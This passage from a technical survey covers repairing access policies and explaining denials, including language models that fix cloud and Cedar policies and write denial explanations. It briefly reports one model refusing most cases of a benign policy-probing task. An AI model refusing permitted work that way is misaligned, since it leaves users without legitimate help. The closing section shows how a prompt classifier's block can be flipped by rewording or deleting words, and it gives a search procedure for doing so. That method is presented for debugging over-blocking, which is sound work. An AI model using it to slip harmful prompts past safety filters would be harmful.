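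The difference between 44 and 2 percent is too large to dismiss, but it depends on one expert's judgment of what was insecure, with no second judgment to compare it with. Shen and colleagues also made the security needs in each scenario easy to understand, whereas an administrator in a real organization may not know who is supposed to see what.

The study also cannot show which part of the report helped, because no group received only one part. The report contained the related settings, the rule that caused the denial, the possible repairs, and their side effects. Participants may have understood the denial better, or they may have picked a safe repair from the list without needing to understand the denial. The result is good evidence for giving administrators the whole report, but much weaker evidence for explaining only the cause.

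### Computing a repair from examples

Multiview suggests repairs by trying out changes. FireMason, which Hallahan, Zhai and Piskac describe in *Automated Repair By Example for Firewalls*, instead writes new firewall rules from the administrator's examples of correct behavior, such as "drop packets from this address". An example can cover a whole class of packets. FireMason also proves that the new rules have no side effects beyond what the administrator specified.

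Let *G* be the old firewall and *G′* the repaired one. FireMason guarantees two things about every packet *x*:

- If *x* matches an example, *G′(x)* is the action given in that example.
- If *x* matches no example, *G′(x)* = *G(x)*.

In one case, an administrator tries to block an address by adding a rule at the end of the list, but an earlier rule still accepts some of its packets. FireMason can confirm the fault by producing a packet that gets through. To repair it, FireMason finds the existing rule most similar to the new one, inserts the new rule there, and uses a logic solver to check both guarantees. If the check fails, it tries a higher position. The top of the list always works, but FireMason uses it only as a last resort, because related rules are easier to maintain when they are together.

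Hallahan and colleagues recreated ten problems from help forums. FireMason repaired the seven that involved ordinary rules in a quarter of a second or less. The other three needed rate limits, which cap how many packets may arrive in a given time, and took between half a second and 21 seconds. If two examples contradict each other, FireMason prompts the administrator to resolve the conflict, unless the examples have times attached and a rate limit can satisfy both.

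The guarantees don't protect against faulty examples. In one of the ten problems, the administrator wants to use SSH, the encrypted remote login service, to reach a single computer, but the examples and the resulting rules accept all traffic to and from that computer. The rules satisfy both guarantees even though they grant more access than the administrator asked for. In another SSH problem, an example specifies protocol 22, but SSH uses port 22 of protocol 6 (TCP), so the new rules would match the example without affecting SSH traffic. Hallahan and colleagues checked all ten repairs by hand and judged them correct, which suggests that a person can easily overlook a faulty example.

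FireMason repairs a firewall by adding rules. Sometimes it is better to correct an existing rule, which requires a tool to find the part that is wrong. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Bug Removal for Software-Defined Networks*, do this by extending negative provenance, the method Y! uses to explain why a packet never arrived. Y! treats the network's control program as fixed, but their extension, meta provenance, also treats the program's text as data, so it can identify a constant or condition in a rule as a cause of a missing event.

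The main example for meta provenance is a backup web server that receives no requests. The operator copied a rule written for switch 2 to use on switch 3, but forgot to change the switch number. Meta provenance traces the missing requests to a missing forwarding entry in switch 3. The copied rule would have created that entry if its condition had specified switch 3 instead of switch 2. This counterfactual changes the program rather than the packet, and the change is also a repair.

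There are infinitely many ways to change a program, but most are irrelevant to the missing event. Wu and colleagues also assume that real bugs tend to be small, so their system first explores changes that touch the fewest parts of the program. It then tests the candidates on recorded traffic and removes those that fail or cause trouble elsewhere. The operator receives a ranked list of repairs, typically within a minute for problems of moderate complexity. Wu and colleagues chose not to apply repairs automatically because a tool cannot determine what the operator intended. Testing on recorded traffic, which Microsoft's rule impact analyzer also relies on, is weaker than a proof like FireMason's.

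### Language models that correct policies

Language models can now draft and repair access policies, and researchers have measured how much it helps to tell the models what is wrong with a policy. In *CloudFix*, Hall, Ungaro and Eiers (2025) collected 282 faulty policies for Amazon's cloud services from a support forum. For each policy, they generated a list of requests that a correct version should allow or deny. A model then had up to five attempts to produce a policy that handled every request correctly.

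In one condition, the model received the policy and the list. In the other, it also received a report that matched each wrong decision to the responsible statement in the policy. CloudFix finds that statement by using a solver to test each statement separately, much as Multiview leaves only one rule on. If no statement allows a request that should succeed, the report records only that the denial came from the default.

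| Requests per policy | Complete repairs without fault report | Complete repairs with fault report |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48.2% | 84.0% |
| 20 | 52.8% | 60.3% |
| 30 | 22.3% | 54.3% |
| 50 | 0.0% | 2.5% |

Naming the faulty statement helped a great deal with 10 or 30 requests, but hardly at all with 50. These results come from CodeLlama-7B, a small model that was the best of the four Hall and colleagues tested, so the sharp drop at 50 requests may reflect the model more than the method. A repair also counts as complete if the policy decides the listed requests correctly, so the repaired policy may still allow other requests that it should deny.

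*Reparo* (Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared kinds of feedback more directly, using 51 policies or policy statements that the policy language's official checking tool had rejected as invalid. A model that saw the tool's error log repaired 49 of them. It repaired 43 when given three worked repairs of similar faults instead, and none when given three valid policies from other projects and no account of the error.

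A valid policy can still make wrong decisions. Mostofa and colleagues used other models to write test requests and expected decisions from each project's code and documentation. After repair, nearly all the generated policies were valid, but in two of the three policy languages they agreed with the expected decisions in only 76 to 87 percent of tests. In the third, they agreed in at least 98 percent. Some disagreements will come from errors in the tests, since a manual review found between 3 and 9 percent of sampled tests to be wrong.

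*AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) gives the model feedback about decisions and checks those decisions for all possible requests rather than for a list of requests. The model writes policies in Cedar, a language designed so that a solver can compare two policies exactly. Before the model writes anything, AutoCedar fixes a target using floors, which are sets of requests the policy must allow, and ceilings, which limit what it may allow. The policy passes when *L* ⊆ *P* ⊆ *U*, where *L* is the set of all requests in the floors, *P* is the set the policy allows, and *U* is the set of all requests within the ceilings.

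If the policy denies a request in the floor, it is overbroad, and AutoCedar prompts the model to loosen it. If the policy allows a request above the ceiling, it is overnarrow, and AutoCedar prompts the model to tighten it. In both cases the model also receives a counterexample, a specific request that the policy decides wrongly.

Vatsa and colleagues took a correct policy that let a musician's band and producer download the tracks of a new album, except those under embargo, and deliberately removed the embargo rule. The solver returned a request in which the producer downloads an embargoed track, and AutoCedar sent the model a message that the policy was too permissive. In a test on software for managing conference papers, the model produced an overly strict policy without any deliberate change by the researchers. This first policy denied reviewers access to their own submitted reviews. After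 an instruction to loosen the policy, the model's second attempt passed all 79 checks.

With each of two models, AutoCedar produced a passing policy for all 221 tasks in a benchmark that supplies the target. It needed fewer than three attempts on average. To measure how much the feedback helped, Vatsa and colleagues ran 100 of the tasks under four conditions.

| What the model received | Tasks passed | Mean violations left |
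|---|---|---|
| Task description, one attempt | 85 | 15.58 |
| Target as well, one attempt | 84 | 0.27 |
| Verifier's ordinary output, repeated attempts | 94 | 0.10 |
| AutoCedar's full feedback, repeated attempts | 100 | 0.00 |

Seeing the target did not increase the number of tasks passed, but it brought the failed policies much closer to passing. The step from 84 to 94 combines feedback with extra attempts, so feedback may not account for the whole gain. The last step is a fairer comparison of ways to explain a fault, because both conditions allow repeated attempts and their costs are similar. The remaining six tasks passed with AutoCedar's more explicit messages.

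A policy can pass every check and still not do what the organization wants, because the target may be wrong. In a separate test, Vatsa and colleagues compared AutoCedar's policies with 200 reference policies it had not seen. AutoCedar's policy matched the reference exactly in 178 cases, compared with 132 when the same model wrote the policy directly. Three runs did not finish, and the other 19 produced policies that passed every check but were wrong because of errors in the target.

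AutoCedar builds the target from small statements, each linked to a sentence in the written requirements and approved by a reviewer, who can be a person or another model. This makes later repairs easier to contain. If the musician decides that "the producer" should mean only the producer of this album, AutoCedar sends that one sentence back for revision and leaves the other approvals in place. It then checks the new policy against the whole revised target. Vatsa and colleagues have not yet evaluated the system with human reviewers, so it is unclear how many errors in the target people would catch.

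### Why excess access draws few complaints

Most of these repairs start when someone reports a problem. Shen and colleagues observe that users generally contact an administrator only when the system denies them something, and rarely notice or complain about excess permissions. They give no count, but the pattern is easy to explain. Users who are wrongly blocked find out at once and want the problem solved, while those with too much access can do everything they need to and may never discover what else they could open. An intruder who discovers the excess access has good reason to keep quiet, and the owner of the exposed files sees no error message.

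Complaints are therefore a poor measure of how a guardrail is failing. The guardrail described earlier wrongly blocks 20 of 1,000 harmless requests and wrongly allows 5 of 50 harmful ones. The administrator could receive up to 20 complaints about the blocked requests and possibly none about the harmful requests it allowed, even though the false negative rate (10%) is five times the false positive rate (2%). An administrator who relied on complaints alone could conclude that the guardrail's only fault is being too strict.

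Repairs therefore tend to loosen the rules, because few complaints give administrators a reason to tighten them. If the 38.1 percent figure held elsewhere, 100 repaired denials would leave about 38 new security faults, even though the repairs would satisfy the users who had complained. Xiang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) add in *Testing Access-Control Configuration Changes for Web Applications* that administrators often test such changes by hand and unsystematically, or not at all.

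The faults may then stay hidden until a security incident occurs. Shen's dissertation lists several such incidents, including a leak of information on 154 million US voters from a database with no password. Mostofa and colleagues mention a 2023 case in which Microsoft researchers attached an overly permissive access token to a download link. The token was meant to share one dataset but exposed 38 terabytes of sensitive data.

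People do report overnarrow rules when they can see the unwanted traffic, which is much more conspicuous than unauthorized reading of a file. One of the forum posts that Hallahan and colleagues used came from an administrator who was still receiving packets from an address she had tried to block. Another came from someone whose server was under attack from a flood of connection requests.

Finding rules that are too narrow therefore usually requires a deliberate search. In AutoCedar, a ceiling describes what the policy must never allow, so the solver can find a forbidden request that the policy would allow before anyone makes it. But someone still has to set the ceiling and the floor correctly. Of the 19 finished policies that differed from the reference, 17 had a floor that required them to allow requests they should have denied.

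## Language models that explain denied requests

A family in the United States applies for public housing. Its net assets are above the $100,000 limit, and it owns a home it could live in. Under the rules of the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), each of these facts bars admission on its own. Gemma-4-12B, a small language model given the rules and the application, explained that the family's assets exceed the limit. This explanation is true and cites the right regulation, but if the family brings its assets under the limit and reapplies, the housing authority will turn it down again because of the home.

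*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) uses this case to introduce a fault that can arise when organizations let language models write denial messages. The rule system still makes the decision, and the model only explains it. Anyone who has the rules can therefore check the explanation exactly, which is not possible when a model explains its own refusal.

### Recourse validity

An explanation is recourse-valid if changing the facts it cites can get the request allowed without changing the goal, which is the set of facts that describe what the person asked for. At the payroll gate, the goal is the resource, so telling a contractor who wants payroll that she could open the wiki doesn't help her.

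For that gate, *r* is the contractor's request and *G(x)* is the decision on any request *x*. Let *E* be the set of facts that an explanation cites, excluding the goal. The explanation is recourse-valid if changing only facts in *E* can turn *r* into a request *x* with *G(x)* = allow.

This test is generous because an explanation passes if some new values for the cited facts would work, even if it doesn't give those values. Citing more facts can only help an explanation pass, so Arunkumar also reports precision, the share of cited facts that belong to some sufficient reason. The test also treats everything except the goal as something people can change. A stricter version holds fixed whatever a person can't reasonably change, such as citizenship. Under this version, no explanation can give the contractor recourse, since she can't become an employee.

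The goal-fixed reasons for a denial are the minimal sets that remain after the goal is removed from each sufficient reason. The contractor's denial has the sufficient reasons {role, resource} and {device}, so its goal-fixed reasons are {role} and {device}. If the goal alone does not force the denial, an explanation is recourse-valid exactly when it cites at least one fact from every goal-fixed reason (Arunkumar, Proposition 1). This is the same hitting-set duality, with the goal held fixed.

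The proof adapts the argument for change sets. If the contractor's message cites only the contractor rule, then *E* is {role}, and her unmanaged laptop still forces a denial. The same happens whenever an explanation omits a goal-fixed reason, because that reason and the goal stay unchanged and together force the denial.

If the message cites both role and device, only the resource and the hour stay fixed. Suppose these two facts were enough to force a denial. They would then contain a complete sufficient reason, and removing the goal from it would leave a goal-fixed reason that includes neither role nor device. No such reason exists, so some choice of role and device must lead to the request being allowed.

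Corollary 1 applies this to an explanation that gives exactly one goal-fixed reason, which is recourse-valid only if that reason shares a fact with every other goal-fixed reason. Any one reason is enough if they all share a fact, but every single-reason explanation fails if the reasons have no facts in common, as in the housing case. An organization can therefore tell from its rules which denials need more than one reason, before a model writes any explanation.

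As with the auditor at the payroll gate, changing one rule would not be enough. The application would still fail even if an administrator waived the asset limit for this family.

### How often one reason is enough

Arunkumar converted seven real rule systems into programs that decide every possible combination of facts. Two are example policies in Cedar, the policy language that AutoCedar also uses. Two come from Gatekeeper, which checks requests to run software on Kubernetes, a system for managing containers (packaged programs). The other three encode US rules for food assistance (SNAP), federal student aid and public housing. The last two columns of the table show shares of the denials with two or more goal-fixed reasons.

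| Rule system | Possible denials | With two or more reasons | No single reason gives recourse | No recourse if unchangeable facts stay fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document sharing (Cedar) | 4,504 | 1,900 | 95% | 15% |
| Code hosting (Cedar) | 336 | 16 | 0% | 0% |
| Allowed software sources (Gatekeeper) | 448 | 192 | 100% | 0% |
| Privileged containers (Gatekeeper) | 276 | 56 | 100% | 0% |
| Food assistance | 3,108 | 2,176 | 95% | 45% |
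| Student aid | 3,428 | 3,246 | 99.8% | 70% |
| Public housing | 2,292 | 2,204 | 100% | 86% |

When several reasons for a denial apply, a single correct reason almost never gives recourse in six of the seven systems. Code hosting is the exception, as Corollary 1 predicts, because its reasons all share one fact, the user's role.

An explanation has to keep the developer's goal fixed. The rule on privileged containers, for example, exempts updates, so changing the request to an update would technically resolve every violation at once. That doesn't help a developer who wants to create something new, and no single reason gives that developer a way to get the request allowed.

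These figures show that the problem comes from the way people write eligibility rules, as lists of conditions that are each enough to disqualify an applicant. They count every combination of facts equally, so they don't show how many real applicants have several reasons against them. The last column shows that in most of the housing denials with several reasons, facts such as immigration status are already enough for a denial, so the most useful message would be that no change can help. Arunkumar did not measure whether models give that message.

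### What the models wrote

For each system, Arunkumar drew 30 denials with several reasons and 30 with one, for 420 cases in total. The denials with several reasons were drawn with the goal allowed to change, so a few have only one reason or none when the goal is held fixed. Twenty models, from open ones with 8 billion parameters to the leading commercial ones, wrote five explanations for each prompt. The larger models handled only the cases with several reasons. The default prompt contained the policy, the request and the decision, and asked for two to four sentences for an audit log.

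The models wrote 141,750 explanations in all. Another model listed the facts each explanation cited, and a program then computed recourse validity. Arunkumar labeled 200 explanations by hand as a check, and the verdict on recourse matched the program's for 95 percent of them.

The table gives results for seven of the models on denials that had several reasons. "True reason" is the share of explanations that gave a reason found in the policy's trace.

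| Model | True reason | Recourse-valid | Recourse-valid when asked for every rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 88% | 23% | 84% |
| Qwen3-14B | 92% | 40% | 79% |
| Qwen3-32B | 87% | 54% | 84% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 82% | 70% | 84% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 80% | 97% | 98% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89% | 96% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96% | 99% | 99% |

How often a model gives a true reason is almost unrelated to how often its explanations are recourse-valid. Gemma-3-12B gave a true reason more often than Gemma-4-31B, but its explanations were recourse-valid in only 23 percent of cases, the lowest rate of all 20 models. Recourse validity instead rises with general capability, with a rank correlation of 0.88 against a published capability index. All five commercial models had recourse-validity rates between 92 and 99 percent.

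Performance on the hardest cases is weaker than those averages suggest. The next table gives recourse validity by the number of goal-fixed reasons. The reasoning models are four open models that worked through the problem at length before answering.

| Goal-fixed reasons | Small open models | Reasoning models | Commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 59% | 97% | 99% |
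| 3 | 33% | 92% | 98% |
| 4 or more | 12% | 76% | 84% |

When a request is denied for four or more reasons, a person has to change 4.5 facts on average, and an explanation that omits one is useless as a guide. Even the commercial models failed in about one in six of these cases. Only 34 of the sampled cases had this many reasons, so the figures in the bottom row are less certain than the others.

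To see how models choose among reasons, Arunkumar ran further tests on GlassGate, an invented gate that checks what an AI agent may do with its tools. GlassGate comes from Arunkumar's earlier benchmark, also from 2026. It has eight block rules and, like the payroll gate, stops at the first match. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the reason of the rule that fired in 95 percent of its explanations, which is the faithful answer, but only 75 percent were recourse-valid. When the prompt instead presented the rules as independent and their order as meaningless, the gate's decisions stayed the same, but Haiku no longer treated the first match as the only reason, and its recourse validity rose to 100 percent.

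The order of the rules affected the smaller models' choices less, and these models tended to pick striking rules. All five open models in this comparison most often cited the rule against writing to unknown internet domains, even when a shorter reason was available. When they gave only one reason, any two of them agreed on it 60 to 80 percent of the time, compared with 37 to 48 percent by chance. A second model would therefore often leave out the same thing as the first.

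### Why checks for correctness miss the fault

An organization might test its explanations by checking whether the reasons are true. Arunkumar used AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well such checks work. AUROC is the probability that a check gives a randomly chosen recourse-valid explanation a higher score than a randomly chosen invalid one, with ties counting half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect check scores 1.

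When a denial had one reason, checking whether the small open models' explanations gave a true reason worked well, with an AUROC of 0.93. For denials with several reasons, the AUROC fell to 0.49 across all 20 models. Two finer measures did no better. One was causal recall, the score from the GlassGate benchmark. An explanation gets full marks on causal recall if it covers any one reason completely. The housing explanation and 17,859 others got full marks, but 37 percent of those others left the person without recourse.

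Language models made the same mistake when asked to grade whether an explanation's reasons were correct. Three judges gave 84 to 89 percent of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5, with AUROCs between 0.56 and 0.62. Arunkumar also asked them whether the request would be allowed if the person changed exactly the facts named. On this question, the strongest judge, GPT-6 Luna, reached an AUROC of 0.97 and Gemma-4-31B reached 0.92, but Qwen3.8-27B reached only 0.67. Asking the right question is therefore not enough if the judge is weak, and only the exact computation showed which judges were good enough.

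Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RGDT-Bench*, found a related problem in tasks where the model both makes and explains the decision. They gave six models written rules and case facts from areas such as contracts and government regulations, and compared each model's reasoning with the grounds that the rules require. On average, 40.2 percent of correct decisions came with incomplete or inconsistent grounds. In one example, a model rightly rejects a claim but cites a missed deadline, overlooking a valid waiver, when the correct reason is that the policy never covered the loss.

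Although 18 existing evaluators were instructed to look for completeness, the best of them distinguished complete from incomplete grounds among correct answers with an AUROC of only 0.57. A model that Zhao and colleagues trained for this task reached 0.69. Completeness also differs from recourse. Zhao and colleagues require every specified ground, even when one is enough to settle the decision, whereas an explanation can be recourse-valid with one fact from each reason. Arunkumar found that 23 percent of recourse-valid explanations were incomplete.

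### Remedies

Arunkumar compared several prompts on three small models and found that asking the model what the person should change did not help. The figures are recourse validity on requests denied for several reasons.

| Prompt | Qwen3-14B | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the denial | 40% | 23% | 31% |
| Tell the person what would need to change | 34% | 25% | 29% |
| Name every rule that causes the denial | 79% | 84% | 55% |
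| Include this computed minimum change | 90% | 79% | 58% |
| Explain all of these computed reasons | 98% | 99.7% | 87% |

Asking for every rule takes one extra sentence, and it raised the scores of all 14 open models that had started below 90 percent, by 14 to 61 percentage points. However, it also makes explanations longer and less precise. The share of Gemma-3-12B's cited facts that mattered to the decision fell from 90 to 75 percent, so more people may try to change things that make no difference. A full list also reveals more of the policy to an attacker.

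A similar instruction helped much less in Zhao and colleagues' study, where asking for every condition, rule and piece of evidence reduced the rate of incomplete grounds by only one or two percentage points. Their models had to find the relevant conditions in ordinary prose and reach the decision themselves, while Arunkumar's models received the decision and a short list of formal rules. The instruction probably works best when the rules are already in a form a model can go through one by one.

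Reasoning before answering helped about as much as asking for every rule. It raised the scores of four open models from 40 to 77 percent up to 89 to 99 percent. When two of these models were also told to name every rule, they scored 97 to 98 percent overall and 84 to 90 percent on cases with four or more reasons.

The three small models did best when given the computed reasons, which an organization that runs the rules can compute. Supplying the reasons also means that a model doesn't have to infer a policy it hasn't been given. When Gemma-4-31B, the strongest open model, had only the request and the decision, its recourse validity fell from 97 to 58 percent overall, and from 100 to 15 percent on public housing.

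A model that can't read the policy may still be able to test it. In *Procedure without Judgment*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) gave models one GlassGate decision and thirty turns to try altered requests or ask whether a set of facts was sufficient. Claude Haiku 4.5 found an exact sufficient reason in 58 percent of cases, and in 75 percent with an added one-sentence instruction to remove any fact it didn't need. Claude Opus 5 refused most of the cases because it took them for a security task.

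A few lines of code solve the same problem every time, so there is little reason to train a model to do it. The program starts with all the facts and drops each one in turn if the rest are still sufficient. At the payroll gate, it would drop the hour, then the role, then the resource, and stop at {device}. Arunkumar and colleagues trained a small model on 2,000 examples of this procedure. The model was exact in 92 percent of cases on GlassGate but in only 48 percent on three policies it had not seen, where its answers were usually sufficient but included unnecessary facts.

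A denied person needs a change set as well as one sufficient reason, as the housing case shows. The same program can find a change set by starting with every fact the person may change and dropping each one that isn't needed to get the request allowed. For the contractor, it would drop the hour and keep the role and the device.

Explanations of wrongly permitted requests are longer than those of blocked requests because they must account for every block rule that did not match. On GlassGate, a sufficient reason contains three to six facts for a permitted request and two or three for a blocked one.

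### Advice carried out as written

Recourse validity measures whether an explanation points to the right facts, but a person also needs to know what to do about them. Arunkumar therefore had a model extract the specific changes each explanation proposed, made exactly those changes to the request, and ran the rules again.

When the prompt asked the three small models what would need to change, more than 80 percent of their explanations proposed a usable change, but making it got the request allowed in only 17 to 21 percent of cases. Advice worked 59 to 64 percent of the time when the explanation passed the recourse test, and at most 2 percent of the time when it failed. Passing the test is therefore almost necessary for good advice, but far from sufficient.

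The gap persisted when thirteen models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna, wrote messages addressed to the person. These messages were recourse-valid in 37 to 95 percent of cases but worked as written in only 8 to 56 percent. Nobody checked the extraction of proposed changes by hand, so some of these failures may be errors in reading the advice. An organization already has the rules, so it could still run the same test on each message before sending it.

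### How people use explanations of a denial

All of these tests assume that the reader does what the explanation suggests. Arunkumar used language models as readers, and they chose changes that addressed every reason for the denial far more often when the explanation listed all the reasons. This isn't evidence about people, who may misread a message, prefer one kind of message to another, or have information about their situation that the rule system lacks.

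Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025), in *From Facts to Foils*, asked 17 people about explanations in automated homes and offices, where rules control devices such as lamps and door locks. For each of six puzzling situations, participants ranked a causal explanation ("the meeting room door is locked because it is before 8:30"), a counterfactual one ("the door would be open if it was not before 8:30") and no explanation. Participants did not clearly prefer either kind of explanation overall. They found the causal wording much clearer (4.24 against 2.94 out of 5) but rated the content of the two about the same (3.53 against 3.65). They tended to prefer causal explanations under time pressure, and counterfactual ones when they wanted to change the outcome and could make the suggested change.

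These results are only suggestive because the study had so few participants, all of them personal contacts of the researchers. Trapp and colleagues also told participants that every explanation was correct, so the study can't show whether people would notice bad advice.

Bad advice is easy to produce even without a language model. In the paper's worked example, Alice wonders why a lamp is on. Two active rules turn it on, one because it is after 5 p.m. (priority 4) and one because the sun has set (priority 2). A third rule turns it off if the room is empty (priority 3). The system discards changes that Alice can't make, such as changing the sun's position, and tells her that the lamp would have been off if the room had been empty. But one of the two "on" rules outranks the empty-room rule whether higher or lower numbers take precedence, so emptying the room would leave the lamp on, for the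 same reason that reducing the family's assets would not get it housed.

Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, in *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, measured participants' performance rather than their preferences. Participants played career counselors to students who had been turned down for an internship. Each student had zero to five stars in each of four skills, and a course in a skill added one star. Participants chose up to four courses to help the student succeed on a second application in as few semesters as possible, because the student was short of money and at risk of eviction.

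In the first experiment, every participant did some tasks with a counterfactual (a set of star ratings that would have succeeded) and others with reason codes (a ranked list of the three skills that mattered most, like those that lenders give after refusing credit). The hidden rule did not take the course schedule into account. In half of the tasks, following the counterfactual took three semesters although a two-semester plan existed. Two further experiments compared reason codes with bars showing how much each skill mattered, and with a pair of counterfactuals. About 100 people took part in each experiment.

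| Explanation | Applications accepted | Semesters when the schedule suited the advice | Semesters when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| One counterfactual | 78.5% | 2.00 | 2.90 |
| Reason codes | 77.2% | 2.08 | 2.47 |
| Importance bars | 81.0% | 2.09 | 2.62 |
| Reason codes | 79.2% | 2.06 | 2.52 |
| Two counterfactuals | 88.1% | 2.00 | 2.95 |
| Reason codes | 72.3% | 2.01 | 2.36 |

A single counterfactual did not significantly raise the acceptance rate compared with reason codes, and it delayed students by almost half a semester when the schedule was awkward. Most participants simply followed it. With reason codes, they more often weighed the skills against the timetable and found the quicker plan. Two counterfactuals raised the acceptance rate, but when neither suited the schedule, participants still followed one of them and needed a third semester.

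Participants still preferred the counterfactual to reason codes by 74 to 26 percent, mostly because it was specific. An organization that chose its denial messages by asking people which they preferred would have picked the one that served these students worse. However, the participants were advising fictional students for small bonuses, and people facing eviction themselves might study the timetable more closely.

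The result also depends on the kind of rule. The internship decision was a weighted sum of the four skills, so extra stars in one could make up for a lack in another, and someone who knew which skills mattered could improvise. Arunkumar classes these denials as having a single reason. The housing rules don't allow such trade-offs. No reduction in assets makes up for owning a home, so a family that followed a ranked list omitting the home would be refused again.

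US credit law allows lenders to give an incomplete list of reasons for refusing a loan. Regulation B requires them to give the principal reasons, and its official commentary advises that listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. As Arunkumar points out, a lender can follow that advice and still leave the applicant without recourse if an unlisted reason would block the loan on its own.

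## Finding the words that make a classifier block a prompt

Suppose a programmer asks a chatbot "How do I kill a Python process?", meaning how to shut down a running Python program. A separate classifier checks the prompt before it reaches the chatbot and blocks it. The classifier uses millions or billions of learned numbers to compute a score, and it blocked this prompt because the score was above a threshold. No written rule was involved, so there is no record of a rule that would explain the decision. The administrator can still rerun the classifier on altered prompts to see which changes reverse the decision.

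### The smallest edit that changes the decision

Let *f(x)* be the classifier's score for a prompt *x*, and suppose it blocks any prompt that scores above *t*. The task is to find a prompt *x′* that scores *t* or less, reads like something a person would write, and is as close as possible to *x*. A common measure of closeness is the number of words inserted, deleted or replaced. The result is a counterfactual explanation that changes words instead of facts such as role and device.

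A toy classifier that adds up word scores makes the search easy to follow, though real classifiers don't simply do this. Its score starts at −0.9. It adds 1.6 for "kill" and 0.1 for "stop", subtracts 0.2 for each "Python", and ignores all other words. It blocks any prompt that scores above 0.

| Prompt | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| How do I kill a Python process? | 0.5 | block |
| How do I stop a Python process? | −1.0 | allow |
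| How do I a Python process? | −1.1 | allow |
| How do I kill a Python Python Python Python process? | −0.1 | allow |
| How do I kill a process? | 0.7 | block |
| How do I kill a person? | 0.7 | block |

Three of these edits make the classifier allow the prompt. Replacing "kill" with "stop" and deleting "kill" each change one word, but only the replacement leaves a grammatical sentence. Repeating "Python" also works, but nobody would write the result. A search that doesn't require edits to read naturally can return the deletion or the repetition.

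This programmer can get around the block by rewording the prompt, but the next person who asks how to kill a process will run into it too. Fixing the classifier is harder. "How do I kill a process?" and "How do I kill a person?" have the same score, and changing the weight of "kill" would not separate them. Giving "process" a weight of −1.0 would, but it would also let through "How do I kill a person without getting hurt in the process?", which would score −0.3. The classifier has to learn that the effect of "kill" depends on the words around it, which a list of word weights can't represent.

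When a classifier is too narrow, the search can also look for words that would get an allowed prompt blocked. The toy scorer gives "How do I make a person stop breathing?" a score of −0.8 and allows it, but would block it if the writer added the word "kill". That edit shows the administrator that the score depends on the word rather than the writer's intention.

### Searching by deletion

The simplest search hides parts of the prompt and checks the score each time. Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, describe a version for classifiers that judge a language model's output rather than the prompt. The model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so they score a prompt by its results over 10 or 100 runs. A prompt filter that always returns the same score needs only one. Their algorithm has four steps:

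1. Score the original prompt and confirm that it is above the threshold.
2. Replace each word in turn with underscores and score the result.
3. Report every word whose removal brings the score below the threshold.
4. Try pairs and then larger sets of the remaining words, skipping any set that contains an explanation already found.

Each result is a change set whose facts are words. The search stops after five explanations or 60 seconds because the number of word combinations grows quickly. A 20-word prompt has 190 pairs and 1,140 triples.

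Goethals and colleagues ran 1,000 prompts 100 times each through two small open models, LLaMA and OLMo, and searched for the words behind toxic output. They set the threshold for toxicity at 5 toxic answers in 100. One prompt, about the website Breitbart and the Confederate flag, led to toxic output from LLaMA in 9 of 100 runs. Hiding any one of five words, including "Under", reduced this to 2 or fewer. For LLaMA's toxic prompts, the search found an average of 5.00 explanations, the maximum allowed. An administrator who asks for the one word responsible will often get one of several equally good answers.

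Some of these answers may be due to chance. OLMo's output for the Breitbart prompt was toxic in 6 runs of 100, just above the threshold. If the true rate was 6 percent, the unchanged prompt would produce fewer than 5 toxic outputs in about 28 percent of repeated 100-run tests. Hiding a word can also disturb the sentence in ways that have little to do with the word's meaning. For a headline about Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and Donald Trump, OLMo wrote a right-leaning article in 8 runs of 10, but in only 1 of 10 when underscores replaced the word "to".

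A single flip is therefore weak evidence about how a classifier treats other prompts. A better test is whether the words it identifies predict results on new prompts. Goethals and colleagues took the 20 words that appeared most disproportionately in their explanations of right-leaning articles and chose 100 unused headlines that contained many of them. OLMo's articles for these headlines leaned right 49.8 percent of the time, compared with 38.3 percent for random headlines. When the researchers replaced the 20 words with synonyms, the figure fell to 31.4 percent.

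The method did less well on long story prompts, where it hid whole sentences. Paraphrasing the sentences it identified lowered the average negativity of the stories from 0.39 to 0.28, but paraphrasing randomly chosen sentences lowered it to 0.31, so most of the reduction did not depend on which sentences were paraphrased.

### Letting a language model write the edit

Deleting words tends to leave broken sentences, and a classifier's scores for those may not reflect how it treats normal ones. A language model can write a fluent replacement instead, but it has no access to how the classifier decides, so its choice of what to change is a guess.

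Nguyen, Seifert and Schlötterer (2025), in *Guiding LLMs to Generate High-Fidelity and High-Quality Counterfactual Explanations for Text Classification*, tried two ways of guiding it. In the first, a standard attribution method picks out the quarter of the words that most influenced the classifier, and the language model receives this list. In the second, the language model writes five or ten candidate edits, the classifier judges each one, and the program keeps the closest edit that changes the decision. The classifiers in these tests judged whether film reviews were positive and whether one sentence followed from another. These are the results with the language model Llama-3.1:

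| Guidance | Film reviews: decision changed | Film reviews: average size of edit | Sentence pairs: decision changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 46.2 | 45% |
| List of important words | 94% | 45.4 | 40% |
| Classifier checks candidates | 99% | 34.6 | 84% |
| Both | 100% | 32.7 | 73% |

Checking candidates helped much more than the list of words did. Part of the gain comes from having more attempts. But if each attempt at a sentence pair had an independent 45 percent chance of success, ten attempts would almost always include at least one success. The actual figure was 84 percent, so for some inputs none of the model's edits worked. The list may have failed to help because the words behind the current decision aren't always the ones to change. In some failed cases, the language model replaced the listed words with synonyms, which left the decision unchanged.

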